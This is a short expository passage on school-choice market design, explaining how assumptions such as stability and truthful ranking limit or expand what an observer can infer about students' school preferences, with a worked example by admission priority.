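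Assuming so little means the observer learns less, especially about students with low priority. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) makes this point about stability used alone. In the example with four schools, stability alone determines three of the six pairwise comparisons for a student with priority 0.95, one for the student with 0.5, and none for a student with 0.3, who could get into only one school. A city can therefore learn little from assignments about which schools its weakest students would like to attend.

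Researchers have no single default assumption. Che and colleagues review truthful lists, best responses to admission chances, stability and true order within the list as separate approaches, and treat choosing among them as a problem in its own right. *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* offers a framework that can work with various assumptions about what students' choices reveal, including stability. Combining assumptions can reveal more than any one does alone. If the student with priority 0.5 listed schools in her true order and the assignment was stable, she prefers school 1 to 3 and 3 to 4, and therefore 1 to 4. The observer then knows three of the six comparisons, but none that involve school 2.
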